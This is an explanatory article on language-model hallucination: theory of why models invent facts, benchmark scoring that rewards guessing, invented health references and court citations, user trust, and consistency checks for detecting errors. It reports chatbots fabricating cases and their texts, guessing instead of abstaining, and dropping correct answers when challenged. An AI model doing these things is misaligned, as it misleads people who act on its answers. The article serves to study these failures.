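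Once the model has written the name of a case that doesn't exist, it can then invent a court, a date and a quotation to match, because they are the most plausible continuation.

### Facts that follow no pattern

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that a model will invent facts after its first stage of training even if every statement in the training text is true. (Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI.) They start from an easier task, which is to judge statements instead of writing them. Suppose someone makes a list in which half the statements are true ones from the training text and half are false ones picked at random. The model can sort the list by calling a statement true whenever it gives that statement a probability above a certain threshold. Kalai and colleagues proved that

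error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − V/E − δ

where V is the number of acceptable answers, E is the number of possible wrong ones, and δ measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and those of the training text. For a birthday, V is 2 (the right date and "I don't know") and E is 364, so V/E is tiny. δ should be small too, because this stage of training pushes the model's probabilities towards those of the text.

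The proof covers the two ways a model can misjudge a statement. It misjudges a false statement as true when it gives that statement a fairly high probability, which means it will sometimes write it. When it misjudges a true statement as false, the statement's probability is below the threshold for being judged true, along with those of a much larger number of false statements. A model that matches the training text has to give some probability to statements below the threshold, and nearly all of that goes to false ones.

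How well a model can tell true statements from false ones depends on the kind of fact. Spelling follows rules, and the capital of France appears many times in the training text. Birthdays follow no rule, so a model can't work out one it hasn't read. To estimate how many are missing, Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of the birthday mentions in a large body of text concern people whose birthday appears only once, there is roughly a 20% chance that the next birthday mentioned will belong to someone whose birthday isn't in the text. The model would have to guess that one, and would nearly always be wrong.

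A model could memorise every fact that appears only once in the text, so those facts are not necessarily the ones it gets wrong. But if there are many of them, the text probably leaves out many others.

The researchers' summary is that a model should then invent at least 20% of birthdays. Their theorem gives a slightly lower figure:

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of facts that appear once and N is the number of training examples. With s at 20%, E at 364 and N at 100 million, the minimum error rate is about 18%, less δ. With only 10,000 examples, the third term alone is 0.9, so the theorem guarantees no minimum. The theorem assumes that users ask about the same mix of people as the training text covers. If they ask about more obscure people, the error rate should be higher.

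Some errors occur because models read text as tokens, which hides the individual letters, and not because a fact was missing from the training text. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, although there is only one. DeepSeek's R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and got it right. Extra reasoning can fix this kind of error, but it can't supply facts the model never read, such as a person's birthday.

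### Why later training leaves the guesses in place

After this first stage, developers tune the model, and they could teach it to say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that the industry's tests discourage this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or no answer, so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than not answering. The researchers examined ten popular tests, including MMLU-Pro, and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

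OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's own models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered almost every question, getting 24% right and 75% wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52% of the questions and got 22% right and 26% wrong. On a leaderboard that counts only right answers, o4-mini scores two percentage points higher, even though it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. When the models did answer, o4-mini was right 24% of the time and GPT-5-thinking-mini was right 46% of the time.

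Web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because tests still reward guessing when a search fails. Kalai and colleagues want the main tests to penalise wrong answers more than abstentions.

The argument has a weakness, because between the same two models OpenAI halved the attempts and cut the errors by two-thirds while the leaderboards stayed as they were. The tests therefore can't have prevented the reduction, and OpenAI itself writes that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. The scoring better explains why companies may have been slow to accept more abstentions than why a particular model makes things up. Kalai and colleagues didn't measure how much guessing would fall if the scoring changed across the industry.

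Other researchers disagree about how far invention can be eliminated. Xu and colleagues argued in 2024 that hallucination is inevitable in LLMs. Kalai and colleagues reply that a program would never hallucinate if it answered a fixed set of questions from a database, did sums with a calculator and said "I don't know" to everything else. Such a program is possible, but hardly anyone would use it as a chatbot. Theoretical work by Kleinberg and Mullainathan, and by Kalavasis and colleagues, suggests that for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training examples must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. Both sides accept that a model can avoid errors by answering less.

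### Inventions that change and mistakes that stay the same

When a model lacks a fact, its guesses often differ from run to run. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

A misconception that many pages in the training text repeat should be much more stable, like the hypotheses that ChatGPT got wrong all ten times. If a model gives a popular myth a probability of 95%, two runs will both repeat it about 90% of the time (0.95²). If the model instead spreads its guesses evenly over 365 dates, two runs will match only once in 365 attempts on average. Real guesses are less evenly spread, because some dates, such as 1 January, are more common in text. According to the 2025 paper, developers' tuning removes some of the best-known myths, so those that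 remain may be less familiar.

An experiment in the *Nature* paper indicates how many wrong answers are unstable. Kalai and colleagues gave the SimpleQA questions to four leading models of late 2025. They then had each model answer twice and compare its two answers, and counted the question as unanswered if the answers conflicted. They report the share of right answers and a second score, which is that share minus the share of wrong answers. The difference between the two gives the share of wrong answers to within about a percentage point.

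| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Wrong, if two answers had to agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 20% |

The check removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers from the first three models, which suggests that most of those answers were unstable guesses. It removed only about a third of Claude's. Claude had already declined to answer a third of the questions, probably those on which its guesses would have varied most. A substantial minority of the errors were the same both times, so invented or misremembered facts are not always unstable. The check also removed some right answers, from 3% of all questions for Claude to 13% for Grok.

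These error rates are high, but SimpleQA's questions cover obscure matters, such as the years in which Santa Anna was vice president of Mexico, and the models probably answered from memory. The rates don't measure how often a chatbot is wrong when it searches the web to answer an ordinary question.

AA-Omniscience, a test by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, also asks difficult questions that models must answer from memory. For models from the first half of 2026, the website Live in the Future lists "hallucination rates" of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. The rate is the share of questions a model answered wrongly instead of declining, out of those it did not get right. It is therefore higher than the share of all questions the model answered wrongly. GPT-5.5 got 57% of the questions right, so it gave a wrong answer to about 37% of them (0.86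 × 43%).

The website itself makes this mistake when it divides 86 by 57 and concludes that GPT-5.5 gives about 1.5 false answers for every correct one. The correct ratio is about 0.65. The test still shows that GPT-5.5 rarely declined to answer when it didn't know. These rates are some months old, and the companies have since released newer models.

### Health answers and made-up references

In February 2025, researchers asked the chatbots Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok 50 health questions each, split evenly among cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Two experts in each subject rated the answers. They judged 49.6% of the 250 answers problematic, including 19.6% highly problematic, according to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*. The study appeared in *BMJ Open* in April 2026.

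BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions "somewhat" or "highly" problematic* defines a "problematic" answer as one that could plausibly lead a lay person to an ineffective treatment, or to harm if they followed it without professional advice. An answer could be problematic without being false if it left something out or gave unscientific claims the same weight as scientific ones.

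Of the 49 highly problematic answers, 40 came from open-ended questions, which typically asked for a list. This may be because each item on a list is another chance to make an error. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer, perhaps because doctors and health agencies have published so many rebuttals of false claims about them. They did worst on nutrition and athletic performance.

The chatbots refused to answer only two of the 250 questions. Both refusals came from Meta AI, on questions about anabolic steroids and alternative cancer treatments. The answers they did give sounded confident and included few warnings.

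The researchers also asked the chatbots for scientific references. The median score for completeness was 40%, and no chatbot gave a fully accurate list. Some references were invented, but real references can also be incomplete, so the score doesn't measure how many were made up.

The researchers designed the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation or bad advice, and they acknowledge that this may have exaggerated the problem. The chatbots are also nearly two years old. The audit is good evidence that the chatbots of early 2025 gave poor answers to leading health questions, but the 49.6% figure is weak evidence of how current chatbots answer ordinary questions.

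Newer chatbots still invent references. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* examined answers about rosacea, a skin condition. The share of fabricated references ranged from 18.2% to 50.0% for ChatGPT-5.2 and from 10.0% to 58.3% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions, so those answers had no fabricated references but also gave readers no sources to check.

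The answers seem to have improved more. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* tested four chatbots with 11 questions about a wrist injury. Eight of the 44 answers contained an inaccurate or misleading statement, but none was potentially harmful. Copilot and Gemini 3.5 Flash gave four of these answers each, while ChatGPT 5.5 and Perplexity gave none. These results are encouraging, but 11 questions are too few to show that a chatbot is reliable. A chatbot that made errors in an average of one in five answers would still answer all 11 correctly about 9% of the time. Wrist injuries also attract far less misinformation than diets do.

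### Questions about public services

Someone who asks a chatbot about a benefit or a tax deadline may act on a wrong answer without realising it. In *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on such questions for the Open Data Institute (ODI), a British non-profit. They collected 2,781 pages from gov.uk, the UK government's website. A Qwen model used these pages to write 22,066 questions with expected answers, imitating how people ask for advice on forums such as Reddit. Software scored each model by comparing the claims in its answers with the government's information.

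The models were generally accurate, but they rarely declined to answer and their responses were long. Some of their errors could have cost people money. The Open Data Institute gives the example of Guardian's Allowance, a payment for people who bring up a child whose parents have died. OpenAI's small GPT-OSS-20B wrote that a carer qualified only if the child had died. Llama 3.1 8B wrongly answered that adding an ex-partner's name to a birth certificate required a court order. Qwen3-32B wrote, in reply to a pregnant woman, that she could get the Sure Start Maternity Grant in Scotland, where it isn't available.

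These three are small models that few people use as their everyday chatbot. The test also included better-known ones, such as Claude 4.5 Haiku, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4o, but not the strongest models now available.

Majithia and colleagues report "high variance", and the ODI's summary refers to "high levels of inconsistency". Both phrases describe how the quality of a model's answers varies from question to question. A model might explain one benefit perfectly and get the next one badly wrong, and its average score would not show this. The test doesn't show whether a model would change its answer if someone repeated the question.

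Shorter answers were less accurate. The ODI concludes that the models don't prioritize government information when they have to be brief. The scoring may explain part of the difference, because the many easy, correct statements in a long answer can reduce the effect of one serious error on its score. Those statements don't make up for the error if someone wants to know whether they qualify for a payment.

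A model also wrote the expected answers, and people checked only a sample of 100. Three reviewers went through the sample twice, and the researchers used their feedback to revise the instructions for generating the data. Some of the remaining expected answers may be wrong or out of date.

### Invented sources in court and in government

The best-known example of fabrication is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline in New York. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, the claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT for legal research, and their filing cited at least six court decisions that didn't exist. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the citations, the claimant's lawyers stood by them and submitted what they presented as copies of the decisions. ChatGPT had written those too, and they contained more false citations. A chatbot that has invented a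 case can also invent its text, so asking it for the source doesn't confirm that the case exists.

In June 2023 Judge Kevin Castel found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith and fined them and their firm $5,000. He wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). The lawyers also had to write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on a fake decision.

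Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in France, began the database in 2025 to find out how common such cases were. It covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, plus a few in which AI use was alleged but unconfirmed. By late November 2026 it held 2,334 cases from dozens of countries, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

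Most of the cases involve people who represent themselves, often because they can't get a lawyer. They can face worse than a fine. In one of the earliest cases, a Maine court dismissed a complaint against the mortgage company Fannie Mae and ordered the person who brought it to pay legal costs. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that chatbots were what both lawyers and people representing themselves had used most often.

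Lawyers were still making the same mistake in 2026. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, a lawyer filed a brief with several invented citations and then gave evasive replies when the court asked about them. *Fifth Circuit Sanctions Opinion Gives Practical Advice for AI Use* (Coale, 2026) describes how the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court that covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, fined the lawyer $2,500 in February. The court wrote in its ruling that the problem "shows no sign of abating" (Fifth Circuit, 2026).

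The count has fallen since then. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the first seven or eight weeks of the fourth. At that pace the fourth quarter would end at about 200, though late additions could raise the figure. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools, and told Robert that there aren't that many cases "all things considered". This seems right given how many documents courts receive, but the database can include only inventions that a court noticed and mentioned in a decision.

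Some of the fall in the count may also be because courts are missing more of the errors. A lawyer can expose a non-existent case by looking it up, but has to read the decision to find a false quotation from a real case. Calvert (2026) notes in *A Ceaseless Struggle* that, according to the Fifth Circuit, the problem now often takes this second form.

A report that the consulting firm Deloitte wrote for the Australian government in 2025 contained both kinds of error. Deloitte had charged about A$440,000 to review a computer system that helps to penalise welfare recipients. Christopher Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that the published report cited works that didn't exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version, which disclosed that its team had used an OpenAI model, and agreed to repay the last instalment of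 its fee. The department that commissioned the report said the recommendations had not changed.

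## What conflicting answers do to trust, and what the public fears

People can notice a contradiction between two chatbot answers just by comparing them, but they have to look up a court case to find out that it was invented. Seeing conflicting answers might make people trust chatbots less, and it might also make them more careful. The evidence for the loss of trust is stronger.

### Two answers side by side

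In one experiment, 252 people from the United States and Britain answered the question "Which country in Europe has the most Nobel Laureates in science?" The question was hard, and only about a fifth of people in a pilot answered it correctly. Each participant then read one, two or three passages from an AI assistant. The researchers had adapted these from real ChatGPT answers so that each named either the United Kingdom, which was correct, or Germany. Afterwards, participants answered three questions about what they had read and rated the AI's ability on a seven-point scale.

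People who read conflicting passages gave the AI lower ratings. The drop was only about 0.16 standard deviations, but it appeared whether people read two passages or three. One participant wrote, "You can't trust it to give you a real answer." Others noticed the conflict but still thought the AI understood the subject, because its reasoning seemed sound.

Conflict also raised scores on the three questions, by about 0.13 standard deviations. The researchers think it made people read more closely, and several participants said they did. But scores rose only when people read two passages. People who read three conflicting passages often went with the majority, and one felt confident about Germany because two of the three had named it. Three passages were also more work to read.

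This gain is less certain than the loss of trust. People who read consistent passages and people who read conflicting ones had similar average scores, and the difference appeared only after the researchers adjusted for other factors, such as how many of the passages were correct. The scores also measured more than comprehension. Someone who read only passages about Germany and answered "Germany" had understood them but still got the question wrong.

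When the passages agreed, or when there was only one, 54 of the 57 people who had started with a different answer switched to the AI's, including 18 of the 19 who had been right to begin with. When three passages split two to one, only 38 of 54 people (70%) switched to the majority answer. The questions were about the passages, so some of the people who switched may have just reported what the text said without changing their minds.

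The experiment used a single question and text from a 2023 version of ChatGPT, so the exact figures may not apply to other subjects or newer models. It also showed people a conflict they would rarely see in ordinary use, because a chatbot normally gives one answer. The people who read only one passage rated the AI highest.

### A contradiction within one answer

A chatbot can also contradict itself within a single answer, which gives the user a chance to notice. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, studied this with 308 US adults. Each participant used a fictional chatbot called Theta to help answer eight obscure factual questions, each with two possible answers. Participants didn't know that Theta was right half the time. Its answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

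| What came with Theta's answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Participants' overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| An explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered agreement with wrong ones. When Theta gave neither explanations nor sources, participants found its wrong answers more convincing than its right ones, probably because the researchers had deliberately chosen questions that most people in a pilot got wrong.

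ChatGPT had written Theta's explanations, and 3 of the 12 for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is roughly half. Participants agreed less often with wrong answers when the explanations were inconsistent, but they still agreed with 69.7% of them, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent explanations.

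Even this benefit may not carry over to other contradictions. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues didn't add the inconsistencies themselves, so they compared three questions with nine others that may have differed in other ways. The contradictory explanations also contained the facts needed to find the right answer. In one, the chatbot claimed that skin has a higher percentage of water than lungs, then gave 64% for skin and 83% for lungs. If a chatbot answers "skin" on one run and "lungs" on the next, the user learns that something is wrong but not which answer to believe.

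The researchers also watched 16 people use the real ChatGPT in June 2024, and some of them saw it change its answer. ChatGPT told one participant that Tesla's first car had appeared in 2008, and later changed the year to 2006. The participant noticed, asked several more questions and reached the right conclusion. But when ChatGPT's first answer was wrong, participants ended up agreeing with it in 9 of 13 cases.

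### Losing trust and trusting appropriately

A fall in trust isn't necessarily an improvement. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) uses three terms from earlier research on automation. Overtrust means relying on a system more than its performance justifies, and undertrust means relying on it less. Trust is calibrated when it matches how well the system performs.

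Suppose a chatbot gives 90 right answers out of 100. A user who has seen it contradict itself becomes warier of everything it says and ignores 30 answers at random. On average, that user misses 27 right answers to avoid 3 wrong ones. Another user ignores only 13 answers, including 8 of the 10 wrong ones. The second user trusts the chatbot more and is better informed.

By this standard, sources helped Theta's users more than explanations did. With no support, participants agreed with wrong answers 11 percentage points more often than with right ones. With sources alone, they agreed with right answers 5 points more often. Explanations mostly increased agreement with both right and wrong answers.

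Other experiments have found that people's stated trust can fall without their decisions improving. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) also used a chatbot called Theta. When Theta was inconsistent, participants were less confident in their answers and rated its justifications much lower (an average of 4.2 instead of 5.4), but their accuracy did not reliably change. This makes the higher accuracy that Kim, Vaughan and colleagues found with inconsistent explanations look less dependable.

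*PaperTrail* (2026) describes a similar result for a tool that shows the evidence for each claim in an AI's answers about research papers. People trusted the AI less when they used the tool, but their reliance on the AI did not change significantly. With only 26 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest change. The researchers also suggest that time pressure may have kept some people from editing AI text they doubted.

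### After a fabrication or a wrong fact check

Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about their experience with LLM fabrications. Of the 187 who used LLMs, 49% said their trust had not changed, 20% reported a minor decrease and 31% a significant loss.

These figures don't isolate the effect of encountering a fabrication. Only 68% of the users were sure they had encountered one, and 14% didn't know. Some lost trust while taking the survey, when they saw the example it included. "Damn, now I have even less trust," one wrote. Unchanged trust is also hard to interpret, because a user could have shrugged off an error or been sceptical from the start. The researchers recruited participants through their university, LinkedIn and email, so the percentages may not hold for the general public.

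The written answers are more informative. Several people had become more selective instead of giving up on chatbots. One trusted an answer fully if a mistake wouldn't matter, but only 70 to 80% if it had to be correct. Another relied less on ChatGPT for information and went back to googling. Ryser and colleagues see this as evidence of calibrated trust. It may be, but people don't always describe their own habits accurately, and some who claimed to check everything also admitted accepting AI summaries without question.

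Experiments can measure the effect of a wrong answer more directly. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) asked 705 US adults to rate their trust in political headlines on a scale from 1 to 5. Participants then discussed each headline with a chatbot and rated their trust in the headline again. The researchers had built two chatbots on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. One searched left-leaning news sites and had instructions to reflect left-leaning views, and the other did the same with right-leaning sites and views. Participants used both chatbots in the first experiment and chose one in the second.

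| The chatbot's verdict | Change in trust in true headlines | Change in trust in false headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +0.93 and +1.09 | −0.78 and −0.85 |
| Wrong | −0.96 and −1.02 | +0.45 and +0.27 |
| "Unverifiable" | −0.63 and +0.19 | −0.49 and −0.66 |

Each pair of figures gives the average change in the first experiment and then in the second. Correct verdicts raised trust in true headlines and lowered it in false ones. When the chatbot wrongly called a true headline false, trust in the headline fell by about as much as a correct verdict raised it. Wrong verdicts on false headlines had a weaker effect. In the first experiment, an answer of "unverifiable" also lowered trust in true headlines.

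The chatbot's politics made little difference. People usually recognised which way it leaned, but correct verdicts from a chatbot with opposing politics still changed their ratings. The main exception was in the first experiment, where true headlines that were politically distant from a participant gained less trust if the chatbot also seemed politically distant. When people could choose a chatbot, 89% of liberals picked the left-leaning one and 64% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one.

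Both chatbots were right most of the time, partly because they had instructions to consult professional fact-checkers where possible. This limited the harm they did in the experiment, but a less reliable chatbot could do more. He and his colleagues didn't test what happens when chatbots disagree. In the first experiment, each participant used the two chatbots to check different headlines, so nobody saw them give opposite verdicts on the same one.

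### What the polls measure

The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 49% used chatbots and 51% did not. The non-users rated five possible reasons for not using them.

| Reason for not using chatbots | Major reason | Minor reason |
|---|---|---|
| Not interested | 60% | 23% |
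| Concern about personal information | 54% | 24% |
| Don't trust them to give accurate information | 45% | 30% |
| Don't know how to use them | 29% | 26% |
| Others might judge them | 3% | 11% |

Three-quarters of non-users gave inaccuracy as at least a minor reason. That is about 38% of all US adults, including about 23% who called it a major reason. Non-users could give several reasons, and many also had no interest in chatbots, so these figures don't show how many would start using them if the answers became more accurate.

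Misinformation is only one of the public's worries about AI. In the same survey, 71% expected AI to make their personal information less secure, and 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly. Chatbot use has grown despite this distrust. In August 2024, only 33% of US adults had ever used a chatbot, and that older question was, if anything, broader than the new one. Among users, 58% thought chatbots made them better informed and 10% thought chatbots made them less informed.

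Some adults who don't use chatbots still read AI answers in the summaries above search results. Sixty per cent of adults read these summaries and 49 per cent use chatbots, so at least 11 per cent read the summaries without using a chatbot.

People seem especially wary of chatbots as a source of news. In a 2026 survey by the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford University, 10% of people used chatbots for news each week. About a fifth trusted the answers, compared with 37% who trusted news in general. Among people who used chatbots for news, 44% trusted them. People who already trust chatbots are more likely to use them for news, so this doesn't show that experience builds trust. The wider public's caution was reasonable in mid-2025, when European broadcasters found major accuracy problems in a fifth of chatbots' answers about the news.

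A chatbot's error can also damage trust in the news source it summarises. In a BBC survey, 42% of people said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its reporting contained errors. The question was hypothetical, and people may react less strongly in practice. But a reader who sees a false claim next to a broadcaster's name can't easily tell whether the broadcaster or the chatbot got it wrong.

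User surveys give a better idea of how often people notice errors. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, surveyed 1,000 US adults who used AI at least once a month. In May 2025, 81% said they had received false or inaccurate answers in the previous 30 days, and 19% reported none. A third of those who had received such answers said it had happened only rarely, while 19% of all respondents reported errors quite often or very often.

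These figures measure the errors that people noticed, or thought they noticed. A user who believed every false answer would report no errors, so a low figure could mean that the chatbot was accurate or that people weren't checking.

### Whether contradictions cause the distrust

Pew's published questions and the survey by Warren and colleagues covered inaccuracy, trust and checking. None of these polling figures comes from a question about whether people had received conflicting answers or what they did about them. The polls show that many people doubt what chatbots tell them, but not how much of that doubt comes from inconsistency.

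The closest evidence comes from smaller studies. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) set out three rules for how a model should handle conflicting information and asked 299 US users about them. The users agreed with all three and said they would trust and use a model less if it broke them. They were predicting their own behaviour, and the rules concern conflicts in the information a model works from, not changes in its answer between runs.

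*What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025) includes interviews with university students who themselves linked consistency to trust. One said, "If it gives more consistent answers, you can trust it better." Another described the problem as getting correct answers at some times and wrong ones at others. Their comments illustrate how inconsistency can undermine trust, but a few interviews can't show how common this reaction is.

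Most people probably see few contradictions between chatbot answers, so contradictions are unlikely to explain much of the public's distrust. In the survey by Warren and colleagues, comparing answers from several chatbots was one of the two least common ways to check a response. People more often looked for information online, read the chatbot's sources or looked at what other internet users had said. These checks can show that an answer is wrong, but they don't usually show that the chatbot would have answered differently on another run.

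Some people who rarely see a chatbot's answers also distrust them. The non-users in Pew's survey can't be reacting to contradictions from regular use, but some may have tried a chatbot and given up, and others may have heard about mistakes from friends or the news. In Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe's survey, some participants lost trust after seeing an example of an error, which shows that an error can affect people who never received it themselves.

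The experiments suggest that seeing conflicting answers tends to lower people's opinion of the AI. This may contribute to public distrust, particularly among heavy users, but errors in general and stories about them could explain the polls just as well. A much better test would be to give people ordinary access to a chatbot for several weeks and show half of them a second answer whenever it conflicted with the first.

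If people judge chatbots by their consistency, companies could win trust by making answers more stable without making them more accurate. In the Nobel experiment, wrong passages that agreed with one another persuaded nearly everyone.

### Trusting chatbots too much

People can express doubts about chatbots in a poll and still believe the answer a chatbot gives them. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how quickly people learn that an AI adviser is unreliable. Participants answered 30 difficult questions about science, logic and probability, each with two options. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI model instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never. In the first experiment, participants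 learned the correct answer after each conversation.

On the fifth question, the model always disagreed with the participant. People adopted its answer 95% of the time if it had been right in all four earlier conversations, 80% if it had been right in half of them, and 61% if it had always been wrong. The researchers had picked a question on which each person was unsure, so they estimated that about 40% would have changed their answers by chance.

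Over the first four conversations, the share of participants who gave in to the consistently wrong model when it disagreed with them fell from 56% to 35%. By the end, they also rated it as wrong very often. But when they had little confidence in their own answer, most of them still followed the model.

Without feedback, people didn't learn to tell the consistently right model from the consistently wrong one. Across the experiments, they followed the wrong model 48% of the time and the right one 38% of the time. With feedback, the figures were 21% and 67%. Jones and colleagues had expected people to pick up on indirect signs of unreliability, such as a model contradicting itself or contradicting something the person already knew. If there were any such signs, they weren't enough to make people trust the right model more.

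This test was harsher than ordinary use. The researchers allowed the model to make things up and told it to be as persuasive as possible, whereas a normal chatbot isn't trying to win an argument for a false answer. The participants in the first two experiments were psychology students, and the questions were hard enough that those in the first got only 49% right before any advice, no better than guessing. But most chatbot users, like the participants who got no feedback, ask about things they don't know and may never find out whether the answer was right. In the fourth experiment, which did provide feedback, participants followed AI advisers more often than human ones, 83% of the time compared with 65%.

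Surveys suggest that nearly everyone checks at least some answers. In Warren and colleagues' survey of 1,000 people, 39 said they never did and 14 said they always did. But respondents neither clearly agreed nor clearly disagreed that they assume answers are accurate unless proven otherwise.

People's actual behaviour looks less careful. In the Theta experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source, even though half the answers came with links. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) analysed 368,644 cases from real chatbot conversations in which a user replied to an answer that contained something checkable. Users questioned or disputed the answer in 28.7% of these cases.

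These records don't show that people accept 71% of answers without checking them. Users who carried on didn't necessarily believe the answer, and the records don't show whether they opened a link or looked it up elsewhere. The sample also leaves out everyone who read an answer and closed the window, and it includes only conversations that people chose to share. A user asking for help with a poem may have little reason to dispute anything.

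The checks that Biswas and Lin could see also have a weakness, because users put them to the same chatbot that gave the answer. Asking for a source can help if the chatbot provides a real one and the user reads it. Asking only "Are you sure?" is much less useful, because the models in the UNESCO climate study readily dropped correct answers.

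## Using disagreement between answers to find errors

Software can check a chatbot's answer by asking the model the same question many times, starting from scratch each time, and comparing the answers. This is a better check than asking the chatbot "Are you sure?" If the model is guessing, its answers will often conflict, so disagreement can be a warning. The method needs no reference source, but it can't catch a mistake that the model makes every time.

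### Voting on the final answer

The simplest method is to take a vote. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) proposed this for questions with a definite final answer, such as school mathematics. The researchers showed the model a few worked examples so that it would write out its reasoning. They then sampled 40 solutions to each question and chose the most common final answer, ignoring the reasoning.

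Voting works when wrong solutions lead to different answers. Suppose a model gets a problem right on 40% of runs and gives six different wrong answers on 10% each. A single run is usually wrong, but the right answer will almost always win a vote over 40 runs. If all the wrong runs give the same answer instead, that answer comes up 60% of the time and will usually win.

In the original tests, the score of Google's PaLM model rose from 56.5% to 74.4% on grade-school mathematics and from 75.3% to 81.6% on one set of commonsense questions. The score of UL2, a much smaller model, rose only from 4.1% to 7.3% on the mathematics test.

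Stronger models have less to gain from voting. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports the results of voting across five runs on the American law school admission test. On a 77-question exam, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97.4% with or without voting, while Claude Opus 4 got two more questions right with it. On a larger set of 1,037 questions, voting corrected 18 of GPT-5's answers and made no correct answers wrong. Most of the leading models' few remaining errors were identical in all five runs.

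Voting also requires software to count matching answers. A biography or an explanation of a benefit contains many claims, so two versions will rarely match exactly.

### Checking each sentence

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, adapted the idea to longer texts. Their software takes the answer that the user will see and generates 20 more from the same prompt. It then goes through the first answer sentence by sentence and asks an LLM whether each of the other 20 texts supports the sentence. A "yes" counts as 0, a "no" as 1 and an unclear reply as 0.5. The sentence's score is the average:

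score = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x₂₀) / 20

If 4 of the 20 texts support a sentence and 16 don't, it scores 0.8, which suggests that the model made it up.

To test this, the researchers had GPT-3 write 238 encyclopedia-style passages, mostly about people. Human annotators found something false in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. The researchers then ranked the sentences by score and measured average precision, which is roughly the share of flagged sentences that are false, averaged over stricter and looser thresholds. It was 93%, compared with 73% for flagging sentences at random.

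A harder test was to find the seriously wrong sentences in passages that weren't entirely made up. Average precision was 53%, compared with 30% for random flagging, but nearly half of the warnings would still be false alarms. Generating 4 extra texts instead of 20 worked almost as well.

### Grouping answers by meaning

The best-known method is semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues described in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (*Nature*, 2024). It is meant to detect what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that change arbitrarily with irrelevant details such as the random numbers used in sampling. For example, when asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, a model sometimes correctly answered "KRAS G12C" and sometimes answered "KRAS G12D".

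The software samples ten answers and groups them by meaning, because counting different texts would exaggerate the disagreement. "Paris" and "It's Paris", for example, are the same answer to a question about the capital of France. The software compares each new answer with one answer from each existing group and asks an LLM whether the two entail each other, given the question. If they do, the new answer joins that group. If it matches no group, it starts a new one.

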